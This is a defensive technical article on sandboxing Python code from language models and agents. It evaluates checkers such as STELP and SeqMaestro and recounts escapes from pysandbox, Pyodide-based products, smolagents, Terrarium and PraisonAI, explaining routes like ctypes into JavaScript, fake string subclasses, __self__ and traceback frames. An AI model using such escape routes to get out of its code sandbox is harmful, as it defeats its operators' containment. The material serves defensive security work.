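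Researchers at the bank Capital One developed STELP, which adds runtime checks to a static check. It compares the program's syntax tree with a permitted grammar, then executes the tree one node at a time, checking function calls and counting loop iterations as they happen. Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *STELP*, measured a median delay of 0.19 milliseconds compared with `exec`, although the slowest program took 520 milliseconds longer.

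To test its safety, they started with the 164 short solutions in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, and labelled these safe. They then had a Llama model insert weaknesses of twelve kinds, such as calls to `eval`, infinite loops and reads of system files. Human annotators removed unsuitable results, which left 470 unsafe programs. The comparison was with CodeShield, Meta's static checker, which searches code for known patterns:

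| | Unsafe programs blocked | Safe programs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| STELP | 100% | 98.1% |
| CodeShield | 68% | 93% |

The result supports an allowlist over pattern matching for this sort of code, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Shinde and colleagues configured STELP by hand to permit little more than the safe samples needed, then scored it on those same samples. By their own comparison, CodeShield supports only two of the twelve kinds of weakness.

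Of the 470 programs STELP blocked, it stopped 311 for calling a function that wasn't on its allowlist, 70 for an obvious infinite loop, 22 for a forbidden import and 19 for timing out. Another 30 ended in errors such as a missing dictionary key, a wrong type or a division by zero, which would probably have stopped the program in ordinary Python too. The unsafe set also includes programs that write past the end of a list, which can corrupt memory in C but only raises an exception in Python.

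Even a perfect score leaves room for failures. If the 470 samples were a random selection of the harmful programs that STELP will meet, a miss rate as high as about 0.6% would still be compatible with the result at the usual 95% level. At that rate, someone submitting harmful programs at random would have an even chance of getting one through in about 110 attempts, which an automated agent could make in an afternoon. An attacker who studied the configuration wouldn't choose programs at random, whereas the model that wrote the test samples worked from a description of each weakness and didn't revise its code when STELP refused it.

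The third system, SeqMaestro, searches DNA and RNA sequences for biological patterns. A language model writes small Python functions that measure properties of a sequence. The prompts contain rows from the user's data, so a malicious file could influence the code. Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *SeqMaestro*, apply three checks:

1. They inspect the syntax tree. Imports must come from a short list, and the code may not use attributes that begin with two underscores or refer to functions such as `open`, `eval` and `getattr`. The ban covers any reference to these functions, so an alias doesn't help.
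2. They run the code with a minimal set of builtins and a restricted import function.
3. They compile the tree that they inspected, without parsing the text again.

SeqMaestro discards any function that fails and counts it, so if a prompt starts to produce unusable code, the number of candidates falls. This is a sensible way to handle mistakes. Saveliev and colleagues, who developed it, write that the checks make "accidental or casual misuse difficult", but that only isolating the process will stop an adversary with enough patience. They have not built that isolation, and they report no attack on the checks.

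None of these evaluations involved attackers who adapted to the checker. STELP was tested on fixed samples, and the other two systems processed code that their models wrote in normal use. RestrictedPython has been tested harder, because researchers could read its source and look for cases its developers had missed. They were still finding such cases after the developers had spent two decades refining the rules, so a newer checker with no reported escapes has probably just had less scrutiny.

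### What to use a check for

A static check is good at catching a model's ordinary mistakes. It can reject a call to a function that doesn't exist, an import that the environment doesn't provide, or direct use of `open` where the developer wanted the model to use a tool. It catches these before the program runs, whereas a run-time error may come after the program has already changed something. Most of the programs blocked in the STELP figures broke simple rules about functions and imports, which fits this use well.

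Feedback makes such a check more useful. When STELP refuses a program, one model turns the technical error into advice and another rewrites the code. Shinde and colleagues report that this repaired 90.2% of the samples in fewer than two retries, while about 8% needed more than ten. A model can satisfy the checker by removing the step that caused the refusal, even if the task needs it, so the host should rerun the task's tests after each rewrite.

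The same feedback helps an attacker. If hostile text has influenced the model, each refusal reveals what the checker recognizes, and each retry is another chance to get past it. Most legitimate repairs succeed almost at once, so a limit of two or three retries would block few of them. After that, the host can stop the task and record the rejected programs for a person to examine. A fixed message, such as "use the `search` tool instead of importing `requests`", is also safer than advice from another model, which would have to read the suspect code and any instructions hidden in it.

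Developers should be careful about what they promise on the strength of a check:

| Claim | Can a static check support it? |
|---|---|
| The program contains only permitted syntax and import statements | Yes, if the host compiles the tree it checked |
| The check catches most of our model's mistakes | Yes, after tests with the same model and similar tasks |
| The program will finish and use little memory | Only for a very small language with bounded inputs; otherwise the host needs limits at run time |
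| The program can't read files or contact other machines | Not by itself, because this also depends on every permitted object and on the interpreter |
| The check blocks all malicious code | No, whatever its score on a set of samples |

To decide how far to rely on a static check, a developer can assume that it will accept one harmful program and work out what that program could do with the process's access. If the worst outcome is a wasted minute or a spoiled temporary file, the check is adequate, and further work should go into refusing fewer useful programs. If the program could read customer records, adding rules to the checker won't be enough, and the developer has to move the records out of the process's reach or isolate the process.

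Whether static checks are enough depends on how the software is used. A biologist who runs SeqMaestro on her own sequences mainly has to worry about the model's mistakes, and the three checks are suited to catching those. If her laboratory put the same software on a public website, part of the prompts would come from strangers' files, and the laboratory would need the process isolation that SeqMaestro's developers left out.

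## Look for native code beneath the Python layer

Removed names, import lists, guards and static checks all act on Python code. But much of what a Python program does happens in native code, meaning processor instructions compiled from C or a similar language. String formatting got past the guard on `getattr` because its attribute lookups happen in C. Native code can also open a file, start a program or change memory without calling any Python function that the host has replaced. A defender therefore has to find out which operations bypass the restrictions written in Python.

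### How native code gets into a Python program

CPython is written in C, and untrusted Python code runs that C code whenever it uses a built-in type, a function such as `len` or a module such as `math`. A host can withhold some of these, but it can't provide strings without the C code that implements them.

Compiled extension modules add more native code. A program imports them like any other module, and Python loads their code into its own process. NumPy uses them to do arithmetic quickly, and the standard `sqlite3` module uses one to reach SQLite, a database library written in C. If a host permits `sqlite3` but replaces `open` with a function that refuses every request, untrusted code can still read or create a database file, because SQLite opens files without calling Python's `open`.

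A foreign-function interface lets a Python program call native functions that nobody has wrapped for Python. The standard library includes one, called `ctypes`. The program names a library and a function, and `ctypes` finds the function's address and calls it. On Linux and macOS, a program can pass `None` instead of a library's name to search what the process has already loaded, which includes the C standard library:

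```python
import ctypes

ctypes.CDLL(None).strlen(b"abc")    # 3
```

C's `strlen` function measures a string's length, and it works even if the host has forbidden `len`. The C library also has functions that open files and start programs. Some functions in Python's `os` module are thin wrappers around these, so a host that replaces a wrapper leaves the C function in place. `ctypes` can also read and write memory at any address, which lets code forge references.

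In an import audit, `ctypes` therefore belongs with `os` and `sys` among the most urgent results. It can turn up in unexpected places. NumPy, for instance, has a submodule for sharing arrays with C code, and that submodule imports `ctypes`. A defender can list the extension modules in a running process with a few lines:

```python
import sys
from importlib.machinery import ExtensionFileLoader

for name, module in sorted(sys.modules.items()):
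    spec = getattr(module, "__spec__", None)
    if spec and isinstance(spec.loader, ExtensionFileLoader):
        print(name, spec.origin)
```

The list leaves out C modules built into the interpreter and modules the process hasn't loaded yet. Someone has to check whether each module on the list can access files, the network, other processes or raw memory.

### The C code behind a small namespace

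When Ribbens asked Python's developers to break his experimental sandbox in 2016, he pointed out that it permitted only 23 modules and said he could shorten the list. Stinner replied that the code available to an attacker was still huge. He counted 20,156 lines of C behind the `str` type alone and asked whether Ribbens had reviewed them all. Stinner had already reported in *The pysandbox project is broken* (2013) that the two directories holding Python 3.4's core and built-in types contained more than 126,000 lines of C.

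Both counts are out of date, since Python 3.4 was still in development in 2013 and its developers have rewritten much of the interpreter since. They are also crude, because a line count doesn't measure how many lines contain a mistake that untrusted code could exploit, and CPython gets far more testing than most C programs. The comparison is still fair, because a sandbox developer may write two hundred lines of guards and review every one, but the guards work only if the C code beneath them never does something the developer didn't expect. The attribute lookup in `format` was among the 20,156 lines, and Stinner found it in a few minutes.

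Ribbens thought a minimal version might permit single expressions with no builtins. Stinner considered it a waste of time to cut Python down to a calculator, because a developer can write one from scratch, including the parser and operators, and so control everything it accepts. This is good advice for a product that only needs formulas. The developer can cap the size of numbers, for example, whereas a short Python expression with no function calls can exhaust the machine's memory by raising a number to a huge power.

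### Crashes and time limits

An ordinary Python error raises an exception, which the host can catch. An error in C code may instead crash the process, which also stops the host if the untrusted code runs in the host's process. Stinner wrote in 2013 that there were too many ways to crash Python using common types and functions. His sandbox blocked one attribute purely to avoid a known crash.

Many crashes come from memory errors, in which C code reads or writes the wrong location. An attacker who controls what gets written, and where, may be able to make the process run instructions they choose. The `try/except*` bug that affected RestrictedPython was an error of this general kind.

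Some people have argued for changing the interpreter instead. Stinner (2012), in *Sandboxing Python*, quotes a developer who preferred the sandbox in PyPy, another implementation of Python. PyPy's interpreter is written in a higher-level language than C, so the developer expected that much less code would need careful review and that crashes would be much harder to find. Stinner agreed that the design looked better, but replied that some people still used CPython and needed security too.

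Time limits have a related problem. A host may ask the operating system to send its process a signal after two seconds and rely on a Python function to stop the untrusted code. CPython only runs that function between bytecode instructions, so a single call that spends a minute in C can delay it for a minute. Stinner removed the timeout from his own sandbox because it didn't work on C functions that use a lot of processor time. A counter that limits loop iterations misses them as well, since the loop is in C. This harmless line is a useful test:

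```python
sum(range(10**9))    # one call, a billion additions in C
```

If the native call runs for twenty seconds despite a two-second limit, the limit works only when the interpreter can check it. In the standard build of CPython, the host's other threads also can't run Python code until the call returns. Putting the code in a separate process avoids both problems. The operating system can kill that process at any point, and the host survives if it crashes.

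### What WebAssembly isolates

Pyodide seems to offer a way to contain this C code. It is CPython compiled to WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that run inside a JavaScript runtime such as a browser. The runtime confines a WebAssembly program's memory accesses to the program's own block of memory, so a bug in CPython's C code that writes to the wrong place can corrupt Python's data but not the host's.

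A WebAssembly program also has no direct access to files or the network. It can reach them only through functions that its JavaScript host supplies. Emscripten, the compiler that Pyodide's developers use, generates most of these functions, and many imitate an operating system. For example, when code in Pyodide calls `open('notes.txt')`, it normally gets a file in a simulated filesystem made of JavaScript objects, not one on the host's disk.

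But Emscripten also provides functions that take a piece of text and have the host evaluate it as JavaScript. They are useful to a C program that needs something from the web page around it. They also mean that the strength of the isolation depends on what the host's JavaScript can do:

```
untrusted Python
    |   import rules and removed names apply here
    v
CPython's C code and ctypes
    |   WebAssembly confines this code to its own memory
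    v
functions that Emscripten provides
    |   some of them evaluate JavaScript in the host
    v
JavaScript host (a browser, Node.js or Deno)
    |   files, processes, environment variables
    v
operating system
```

Developers who embed Pyodide usually remember to block `js`, its module for calling JavaScript from Python. `ctypes` can also reach JavaScript, but it is easier to overlook because a WebAssembly program seems to have no C libraries for it to load. `ctypes` can treat the compiled program itself as a library and look up the functions already loaded, including Emscripten functions that evaluate JavaScript. Calling one of them lets Python code run JavaScript in the host without breaking WebAssembly's memory protection, because the host provides the function.

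This matters less in a browser tab, because browsers already treat a page's JavaScript as untrusted. The code could still act within the user's session on that page, though. On a server, the JavaScript host is often an ordinary program with disk access.

### Seven products with the same gap

Tokarev and Pearl (2026) looked for this gap in seven products that ran Python in Pyodide and found it in all of them. Each product blocked some imports or functions but left `ctypes` available. The two researchers, who work for the security company Cyera, wrote up the study as *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* for the DEF CON conference in August 2026.

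| Product | What it runs in Pyodide | JavaScript host | CVE and severity out of 10 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Python steps in automated workflows | Node.js | CVE-2025-68668, 9.9 | Moved Python to external runners |
| Grist | Spreadsheet formulas | Node.js | CVE-2026-24002, 9.1 | Moved Pyodide to Deno |
| Terrarium | Code from users or models | Node.js | CVE-2026-61522, 9.3 | Archived without a fix |
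| smolagents | Agents' code, if the developer chose this executor | Deno | CVE-2026-10613, 8.3 | Removed the executor |
| langchain-sandbox | Code from models or users | Deno | None | Archived |
| stlite | Desktop versions of Streamlit data apps | Node.js, with an optional setting | None | No code change |
| cibuildwheel | Tests of Python packages | Node.js | None | No code change |

n8n is a good example of how the gap arises. It automates office work by connecting services such as databases, chat and customer records, and users can add steps written in Python. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *N8Scape (Pyodide sandbox escape)*, explain that n8n blocked `os.system`, the `js` module and one known route through JavaScript objects. It didn't block `ctypes`, which reached the function that `os.system` wraps. It also left open an internal Pyodide function for evaluating code, which could run a program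 in a context where n8n's replacements didn't apply.

Anyone whose account could edit workflows could therefore run commands with the privileges of the n8n process. That process had access to the stored passwords and tokens for all connected services. It could also write to n8n's database, so an ordinary user could become an administrator. If n8n ran in a container, the commands ran inside it too, where they could still reach the credentials.

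After the first two discoveries, the researchers searched for projects that combined Pyodide with Python-level restrictions, and they didn't test every candidate they found, so seven out of seven isn't a failure rate for Pyodide products in general. They note that `ctypes` alone doesn't make a product exploitable, because exploitability also depends on which functions the compiled program exposes and what its host can do.

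Cyera also sells security products, so it benefits if the problem looks widespread. Other sources support parts of its account. Hugging Face dropped the WebAssembly executor from its documentation between versions 1.25.0 and 1.26.0, and the CERT Coordination Center confirms that Cohere archived Terrarium. Cyera is the only source for the severity scores of CVE-2026-61522 and CVE-2026-10613, and for the positions it attributes to the maintainers of stlite and cibuildwheel.

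Some of Cyera's dates also conflict. The August study puts n8n's fix in October 2025, but Tokarev and Itach date the report to 27 October and the patch to 24 December. The study puts Grist's fix in December 2025, but *Cellbreak* (Tokarev, 2026) dates the report to 30 December and the release to 20 January 2026. The more detailed timelines are probably right. Either way, administrators should go by versions and settings rather than the month of an upgrade.

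### What an escape reaches in Node.js and Deno

Once code has crossed into JavaScript, what it can do depends on the host runtime. Node.js, the usual runtime for JavaScript on servers, normally lets any code read files, start programs and read environment variables. Recent versions have a permission system, but a developer has to switch it on. Without it, code that escapes into Node.js can do whatever the service's account can do.

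Deno, a newer runtime, refuses these operations unless the process was started with permission for them. Grist made Deno its default host for Pyodide in version 1.7.9. Code can still get from Python into Deno, but according to Tokarev, the demonstrated escapes no longer reliably run commands on the host in the standard configuration. Setting `GRIST_PYODIDE_SKIP_DENO=1` bypasses Deno and brings the risk back. Version 1.7.9 also gave Deno permission to read environment variables, so secrets should not be stored in them.

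Deno's permissions may not restrict code that has escaped, as the two products that already used Deno show. smolagents gave Deno permission to start programs by default to let agents run tools, so Tokarev and Pearl could start programs after escaping. The documentation had described this default as the "minimal permissions needed for execution". In langchain-sandbox, a `ctypes` call used Emscripten's imitation of the operating system instead of Deno's own function for starting programs, and the researchers say that Deno's permission setting didn't govern it. They don't explain how the call bypassed Deno or what it reached, so the result is hard to assess. A developer who relies on Deno's permissions should test that they also stop calls made through `ctypes`.

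Grist already supported a stronger option, gVisor, which separates a program from the Linux kernel. Grist's developers recommend it for production servers. *Cellbreak* warns at length about what an escape could do in a hosted service with many customers, but reports at the end that Grist's own hosted service runs on gVisor. The findings apply mainly to organizations that run Grist themselves and chose the Pyodide setting, often because they couldn't use gVisor.

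### When the maintainers leave isolation to the deployer

The maintainers of stlite and cibuildwheel told Cyera that isolation was the deployer's responsibility, and they made no code changes. Their response is more defensible than it may sound.

stlite packages a data app so that it can run without a server. By default, the desktop version runs Python inside the restricted part of Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications. A developer who wants the app to open folders on the user's disk can turn on a setting that moves Python into Node.js. A malicious app could then do whatever the user's account can do, but so could any other desktop program the user installs. Pyodide is there to make the app portable, and the user already has to trust its developer.

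cibuildwheel builds Python packages and runs their tests before release. A malicious test that escaped from Pyodide could steal the credentials for publishing a package, or alter the package itself, and so reach everyone who installs it. That would be serious. But Pyodide is an experimental option that maintainers have to select, and the same projects usually run the same tests as ordinary Python on macOS or Windows, where a malicious test has nothing to escape from. The tool's roughly 750,000 downloads a month therefore overstate how many people this particular flaw exposes. The better protection is to keep publishing credentials out of any job that runs tests.

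Tokarev and Pearl accept that a library can leave isolation to its users if this is clearly documented. Terrarium and the smolagents executor are different, because their developers offered them as places to run untrusted code. Anyone choosing such a tool should look for a plain statement of what it isolates and what the host must provide.

### A recommended replacement and a partial fix

Hugging Face introduced its WebAssembly executor in smolagents 1.20.0, calling it a "secure, sandboxed WebAssembly environment" in which an agent's code could run safely. JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001434277* (2025), the advisory on the local interpreter's dunder-attribute flaw, named the WebAssembly executor as one alternative. When Hugging Face released version 1.21.0, it recommended Docker, E2B or WebAssembly for untrusted code. The documentation for version 1.25.0 still described the executor as having "strong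 isolation guarantees".

Developers who followed this advice improved security by moving agents' code out of the application's process, but the new process could still start programs on the same machine, so an escape could do much of the same damage. Cyera dates the executor's removal to May 2026 in one place and to "early 2026" in another. May fits better, because version 1.25.0 came out that month and its documentation still included the executor. Anyone who has pinned an older version may still be using the executor, and can check by searching the application's code for `executor_type="wasm"`. Version 1.26.0 offers Docker and three hosted services (Blaxel, E2B and Modal) for running code remotely.

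Code could escape Terrarium, the sandbox from the AI company Cohere, in more than one way. CERT Coordination Center's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) describes one flaw, CVE-2026-5752. Terrarium gave Pyodide a mock version of `document`, the object that represents a web page in a browser. The mock inherited properties from JavaScript's basic object type. Sandboxed code could follow these to JavaScript's global object and then to the internals of Node.js, much as Python code can follow references from a string to every loaded class. The sandboxed code could then run commands as root, the most powerful account, inside Terrarium's container. OSV's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026) rates the flaw 9.3.

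Cohere fixed this route in version 1.0.1 and announced that there would be no further releases. But the fix didn't cover the route through `ctypes`, which Tokarev and Pearl had also reported and which became CVE-2026-61522. Both flaws have a score of 9.3, so the two records are easy to confuse, and a team could install version 1.0.1 and wrongly believe it had fixed both.

*CVE-2026-5752 (GCVE-0-2026-5752)* (2026), a copy of the official record from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response centre, lists version 1.0.1 as affected even by the first flaw, which contradicts the CERT Coordination Center. The CERT notice gives users the option of upgrading to 1.0.1 or moving to another product, but whichever source is right, only moving solves the problem because the second flaw is unpatched.

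### Remove functions, not just their names

If untrusted code doesn't need `ctypes`, the host should delete it and its compiled module, `_ctypes`, from the Python installation. An import rule is weaker, because code that recovers the import function by walking through classes can load any module that is still installed. Deleting the files may break packages that depend on `ctypes`, so those packages' tests need to run again. Code that can write a file and then import it could also supply its own native module, so no directory on the import path should be writable.

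In Pyodide, the developer can also rebuild the compiled program without the functions that evaluate JavaScript or start programs. Tokarev and Pearl recommend checking the file that users actually receive, since a build setting may not have had the intended effect. A defender can check from inside the environment without calling anything, because asking whether a function exists only looks up its name:

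```python
hasattr(ctypes.CDLL(None), "strlen")    # True
```

The defender replaces `strlen` with the name of each function that should be missing. A result of `True` means code can still find the function. A failed `ctypes` import is encouraging but doesn't rule out other routes, such as n8n's internal evaluation function. These removals leave less for an attacker to use, but the process that hosts Pyodide still needs limits from the operating system.

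### What audit hooks record

Python 3.8 added audit hooks (PEP 578), which can monitor some operations below the level of Python functions. CPython reports an event to every hook before it performs certain sensitive operations in the interpreter and standard library, and many of these reports come from C code. A hook can record the event or raise an exception to stop the operation.

```python
import sys

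def log(event, args):
    if event == "open":
        print(event, args[0])

sys.addaudithook(log)
open("notes.txt")        # prints: open notes.txt
```

The C code that opens the file raises this event, so the hook receives it no matter how the Python code obtained `open`, including under another name or through a chain of classes. Other events cover imports, compiling and executing code, starting programs and making network connections. `ctypes` raises one event when it loads a library and another when it looks up a function by name.

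The Python documentation says that audit hooks aren't suitable for a sandbox, because malicious code can easily disable or bypass a hook added with `sys.addaudithook`. The hook above is a Python function in the same process as the untrusted code, and it looks up `print` each time it runs. Code that reaches the hook's global namespace can define a `print` there that does nothing, and the hook will stop logging events.

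According to the documentation, security-sensitive hooks should at least be written in C and installed before Python starts, and the host should remove or closely monitor modules that can change arbitrary memory, such as `ctypes`. Ordinary Python code can't inspect or replace a C hook, but native code in the same process can still overwrite it.

Hooks also miss operations that nobody has instrumented. `sqlite3` reports an event when it opens a database because Python's developers added code to do so. A third-party extension module may open files through the C library and report nothing. A hook can also record that code used `ctypes` to look up a function, but not what the function did.

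Hooks are still useful for detection and testing. A team can run a month of normal tasks with a hook in place and list the events the tasks produce. If an agent that summarizes tables has never needed `ctypes`, a `ctypes` event in production is a good reason to stop the task and read the code. The hook should send each event to a separate process as it occurs, because code that has taken over the Python process can alter any log that process keeps.

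## Read the patch history of a blocklist

A restricted environment's past security fixes, read in order, give a better idea of how it will hold up next year than tests, which show only how it behaves on the day they are run. If maintainers keep adding single names to a blocklist, each after someone exploits it, the list is probably still missing some. If each fix is broader than the last and new discoveries become rarer and less serious, the design may be stabilizing. Python's own record starts with the modules `rexec` and `Bastion`.

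### Why Python disabled rexec and Bastion

In August 2002, when `rexec` was still in Python's standard library, someone reported that untrusted code could escape it by deleting `__builtins__`. Python's creator, van Rossum (2002), replied in *Security hole in rexec?* that the problem was already known and repeated his usual advice, "don't trust rexec". A correspondent objected that the public documentation still presented the module as a safe way to run code, and proposed adding a warning.

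Another hole came up in December. Python 2.2 had introduced new-style classes, and restricted code could modify such a class if the host passed one in. A contributor argued that changes of that size would be rare, so restricted execution could stay in the language and mature. Van Rossum (2002) replied in *known obvious thing or bug (rexec)?*, "Every change is a potential security hole." Earlier that day he had said he was inclined to remove the feature because somebody might naively trust it with real data.

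He disabled both modules the following month. In *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py*, van Rossum (2003) admitted that older versions of Python had known security problems too, but called the holes in 2.2 "big enough to drive an airplane carrier through". One of the holes needed only ordinary use of the new classes. According to a reply in the later mailing-list thread *recec & Bastion ?*, code could use an object's type to create new instances and so get around the read-only restriction on files.

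New-style classes, a general improvement to the language, broke the sandbox as a side effect. In 2003, according to the Python 2.3 release notes, nobody had the interest or time to repair the modules. Peterson later warned about this upkeep in the thread on tav's patch.

### From tav's challenge to pysandbox

tav, whose patch came up earlier, also wrote `safelite.py`, a sandbox that hid sensitive attributes from untrusted code. He challenged Python's core developers to break it, and it didn't last long. Stinner dates the challenge to 2010, but van Rossum's mailing-list thread about tav's patch is from February 2009, so the challenge probably took place that year.

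Stinner still thought the idea was worth continuing, so he added more protections and released pysandbox 1.0 in June 2010. *Python jails* (Stinner, 2011) describes a design that used an allowlist for builtins and modules and a blocklist to hide attributes such as `__subclasses__` and `__self__`. Untrusted code accessed host objects through read-only proxies. The sandbox also ran a chat bot on a French Python help channel, where most of its users were trying to break it, so it got more hostile testing than most sandboxes do.

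Stinner's account of what followed gives each flaw and its fix. The last column is partly inference from what the blocked features normally do:

| When | Flaw | Fix | Ordinary Python that stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| About September 2010 | Code could change the `__builtins__` dictionary and tamper with the sandbox's own functions | Block `dict.pop()` and `del dict[key]` | Removing an item from a dictionary |
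| Soon afterwards | `dict.__init__()` could still change that dictionary | Block the method | Subclasses of `dict` that call it to set themselves up |
| Seven months later | The time limit didn't work on long calls in C | Remove the time limit | None, but the host lost a protection |
| At about the same time | A known CPython bug involving `__bases__` could crash the interpreter | Block the attribute, except on Python 2.5, where another bug got in the way | Listing a class's parents |
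| At about the same time | Code could reach a function's default arguments, though Stinner knew of no escape that used them | Block `__defaults__` | Tools that display a function's defaults |
| Autumn 2013 | `compile()` revealed lines from files on the disk | Block `compile()` by default | Compiling code from text |
| Autumn 2013 | A context manager obtained a traceback that led to the host's frames | Block `tb_frame`, `f_back` and `f_globals` | Debugging tools that read frames |

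For the first flaw, Stinner would have preferred to give `__builtins__` a custom type, which could have refused every change. CPython didn't allow it, because the interpreter's main loop contained its own copy of the dictionary lookup code and needed a real dictionary. So he blocked the operations instead, and harmless programs failed along with the attack:

```python
stock = {"apples": 3, "pears": 5}
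del stock["pears"]        # pysandbox refuses this
stock.pop("apples")       # and this
```

Even then the list of operations was incomplete, as the second row shows. Stinner later changed CPython 3.3 so that `__builtins__` could be another kind of mapping.

### The file that leaked through an error message

In autumn 2013 a public security challenge used pysandbox as its target, and people found two flaws in less than a day.

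One of them was a new way to reach frames, using a context manager, an object whose methods Python calls at the start and end of a `with` block. If the block raises an exception, Python passes the traceback to the closing method, so code can get the traceback without reading `__traceback__`. The code then followed the traceback's frames back to the host's global namespace. Stinner could treat this as another introspection route and block the attributes along it.

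The other flaw let the attackers read arbitrary files one line at a time. `compile` takes the text of a program and the name of a file, which Python uses in error messages. When the text contains a syntax error, Python reads the line with that line number from the named file and displays it in the traceback. Stinner had blocked `open` and the constructor of the file type, but neither restriction applied to Python's own error reporting.

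Stinner called this flaw "the proof that it is not possible to put a sandbox in CPython". That seems too strong, since version 1.5.1 stopped the leak by blocking `compile`. But the flaw does show how much he would have had to know to prevent it. pysandbox already used an allowlist for builtins, and `compile` had been available by default. Its ordinary purpose doesn't suggest that it can read someone else's file. To find such leaks in advance, Stinner would have had to trace what every permitted function does, including when it fails, through all the C code beneath it. The alternative was to change CPython so that tracebacks no longer showed source lines, which would have removed a useful feature for every Python programmer to protect one sandbox.

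The fixes had also made pysandbox hard to use. Stinner wrote that it was no good in practice for anything more complex than `1+(2*3)`. Users couldn't switch off a protection that got in their way, because the sandbox needed all of them. He had started moving untrusted code into a subprocess, but the host then had to serialize every object it shared with the subprocess.

Several companies had asked Victor Stinner, who wrote pysandbox, about using it in production. In November 2013 he told Python's developers that the project was "broken by design" and that a secure sandbox has to enclose the whole Python process. He had doubted his approach for some time. In 2011 he had tried Google's App Engine, whose sandbox sat between Python and the Linux kernel, and noticed that it could allow nearly every module.

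### Ribbens's case for a shrinking allowlist

In April 2016 Ribbens suggested that a sequence of fixes could end. His syntax-tree check refused every name that begins with an underscore, instead of listing the dangerous ones, and if someone found a hole in a permitted module, he could remove that module. He permitted 23 modules, so he could do this at most 23 times, whereas a blocklist can grow indefinitely. Stinner quotes him as saying he could "mathematically prove" that the list had no more holes "by reducing its length to zero".

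Ribbens had some evidence for his approach. Stinner had pointed out that CPython's developers keep a collection of programs known to crash the interpreter, and Ribbens reported that none of them worked in his experiment except one, which only ran for a long time. He conceded that he couldn't prevent infinite loops or stop a program from exhausting memory, and that his approach needed a CPython without bugs that let an attacker execute code.

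Stinner agreed that the design blocked "the most trivial attacks", then broke it with the attribute-copying helper. The obvious fix under Ribbens's method was to remove the helper and continue with a shorter list. Stinner expected others to find a way through whatever was left, calling it "a matter of time, not a matter of whitelists". He also pointed to the amount of C code that even a short list would leave in place.

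Ribbens was right that an allowlist can't keep shrinking forever. But his minimum version was close to the calculator that Stinner thought a developer would be better off writing from scratch.

The two sides were closer than the argument suggests. Nick Coghlan, another core developer, wrote that operating-system sandboxes weren't easy to use correctly but were much more reliable than restrictions inside a language. Ribbens didn't entirely trust operating-system sandboxes either, but he said he might trust a restricted Python running inside one.

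### Five PraisonAI flaws in eleven weeks

Between April and June 2026, vulnerability databases published five flaws in one PraisonAI source file. The last was the format-string flaw in the `execute_code` tool.

OSV's entries for the first two flaws are both dated 29 June 2026 because one database imported them from another, but the flaws had become public long before. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34938* (2026) dates the first to 1 April. OSV's *GHSA-qf73-2hrx-xprp* (2026) gives 8 April for CVE-2026-39888, and OSV's *CVE-2026-40158* (2026) gives 10 April for the next. The fourth appeared on 29 May and the last on 18 June, according to GitLab's *GHSA-pv2j-rghr-v5r9* (2026).

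| Flaw | Published in 2026 | Assumption that failed | Fixed in | Next bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34938 | 1 April | A string's own methods describe it truthfully | praisonaiagents 1.5.90 | Frame attributes missing from one of two lists |
| CVE-2026-39888 | 8 April | Both modes of the tool block the same attributes | praisonaiagents 1.5.115 | Attribute names passed as text, in the other mode |
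| CVE-2026-40158 | 10 April | A program writes every attribute name after a dot | PraisonAI 4.5.128 | `__self__`, which was not on the list |
| CVE-2026-47392 | 29 May | The list names every attribute that leads to the builtins | praisonaiagents 1.6.40 | Format strings, which bypass the list |
| PYSEC-2026-3533 | 18 June | Every attribute lookup meets the list or the guarded `getattr` | praisonaiagents 1.6.59 | Last of the five |

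The first flaw was in the guard that replaced `getattr`. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-484* (2026) reproduces the test that the guard applied to each attribute name, which was roughly this:

```python
isinstance(name, str) and name.startswith("_")    # if True, refuse
```

Python treats an instance of a `str` subclass as a string. The guard called a name's `startswith` method to decide whether the name was safe, so untrusted code could bypass it by passing an instance of a subclass whose `startswith` always returned `False`. Checking first that `type(name) is str` blocks this trick, whichever method the attacker overrides.

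CVE-2026-40158 affected a mode in which the tool runs code directly in the host's process. The static check looked for forbidden names only in the syntax tree's attribute nodes, so a program could get past it by passing an attribute's name as a string to one of Python's special methods. By the next report, the check also searched string constants, most likely in response. It then caught a forbidden name written out in full, but not one the program assembled from pieces.

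The fourth flaw also needed assembled strings, but it started with `__self__`, which links a built-in function to the module containing all the builtins. OSV's *CVE-2026-47392* (2026) says the attack worked despite the patches for all three earlier flaws. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45051* (2026), an entry in a security company's database, attributes the flaw to three gaps but describes four: the list omitted `__self__`, and the check allowed a function that exposes an object's namespace, recognized dangerous calls only by the function's plain name, and missed assembled strings. Positive Technologies suggested adding `__self__` to the list immediately and closing the other gaps as extra hardening. OSV notes that the maintainers added the name.

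Positive Technologies also writes that "each patch introduces a new bypass opportunity", but the record doesn't quite support this. All versions up to 1.6.37 were vulnerable to the `__self__` route, so it existed before any of the patches, and they failed to close it.

### How one list became two

CVE-2026-39888 affected the tool's default mode, which runs code in a subprocess and which a developer would reasonably expect to be the safer choice. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-486* (2026) shows that this mode blocked 11 attribute names, all of them among the 35 that the direct mode blocked. The missing names included the ones that lead from an exception to its frames, and untrusted code used them to get back the real builtins.

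The rules were duplicated because a subprocess is a separate Python program. The host wrote a wrapper script for it, and the script contained its own copy of the rules. Anyone who extended the main list had to remember to update the copy too.

The advisory recommends merging the two lists into one shared constant, which is good advice. Its sample code, however, pastes the longer list into the wrapper, which would leave two lists that could drift apart again. A developer can guard against this with a test that submits the same forbidden programs to every mode:

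```python
for name in BLOCKED_ATTRIBUTES:
    program = "x." + name
    assert refuses(program, mode="direct")
    assert refuses(program, mode="subprocess")
```

`refuses` stands for a function that sends the program through the tool's real entry point and returns `True` only if the check rejects the program before it runs. A test like this is better than comparing the lists by eye, because two modes can have identical lists and still apply them differently.

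Comparing two blocklists can't reveal a name that is missing from both. In the advisory's table, for example, the longer list blocks `f_back`, the link from a frame to its caller, but the list printed further down doesn't include it. The researcher missed this despite having the code open and looking for this kind of omission.

### Repair the route or repair the class

A repair can block one route or every route that depends on the same mistake. The advisory for CVE-2026-39888 included both kinds. One suggestion was to add the missing names to the blocklist. Another was to refuse any attribute beginning with an underscore, which takes two lines of code and doesn't require anyone to know which attributes are dangerous.

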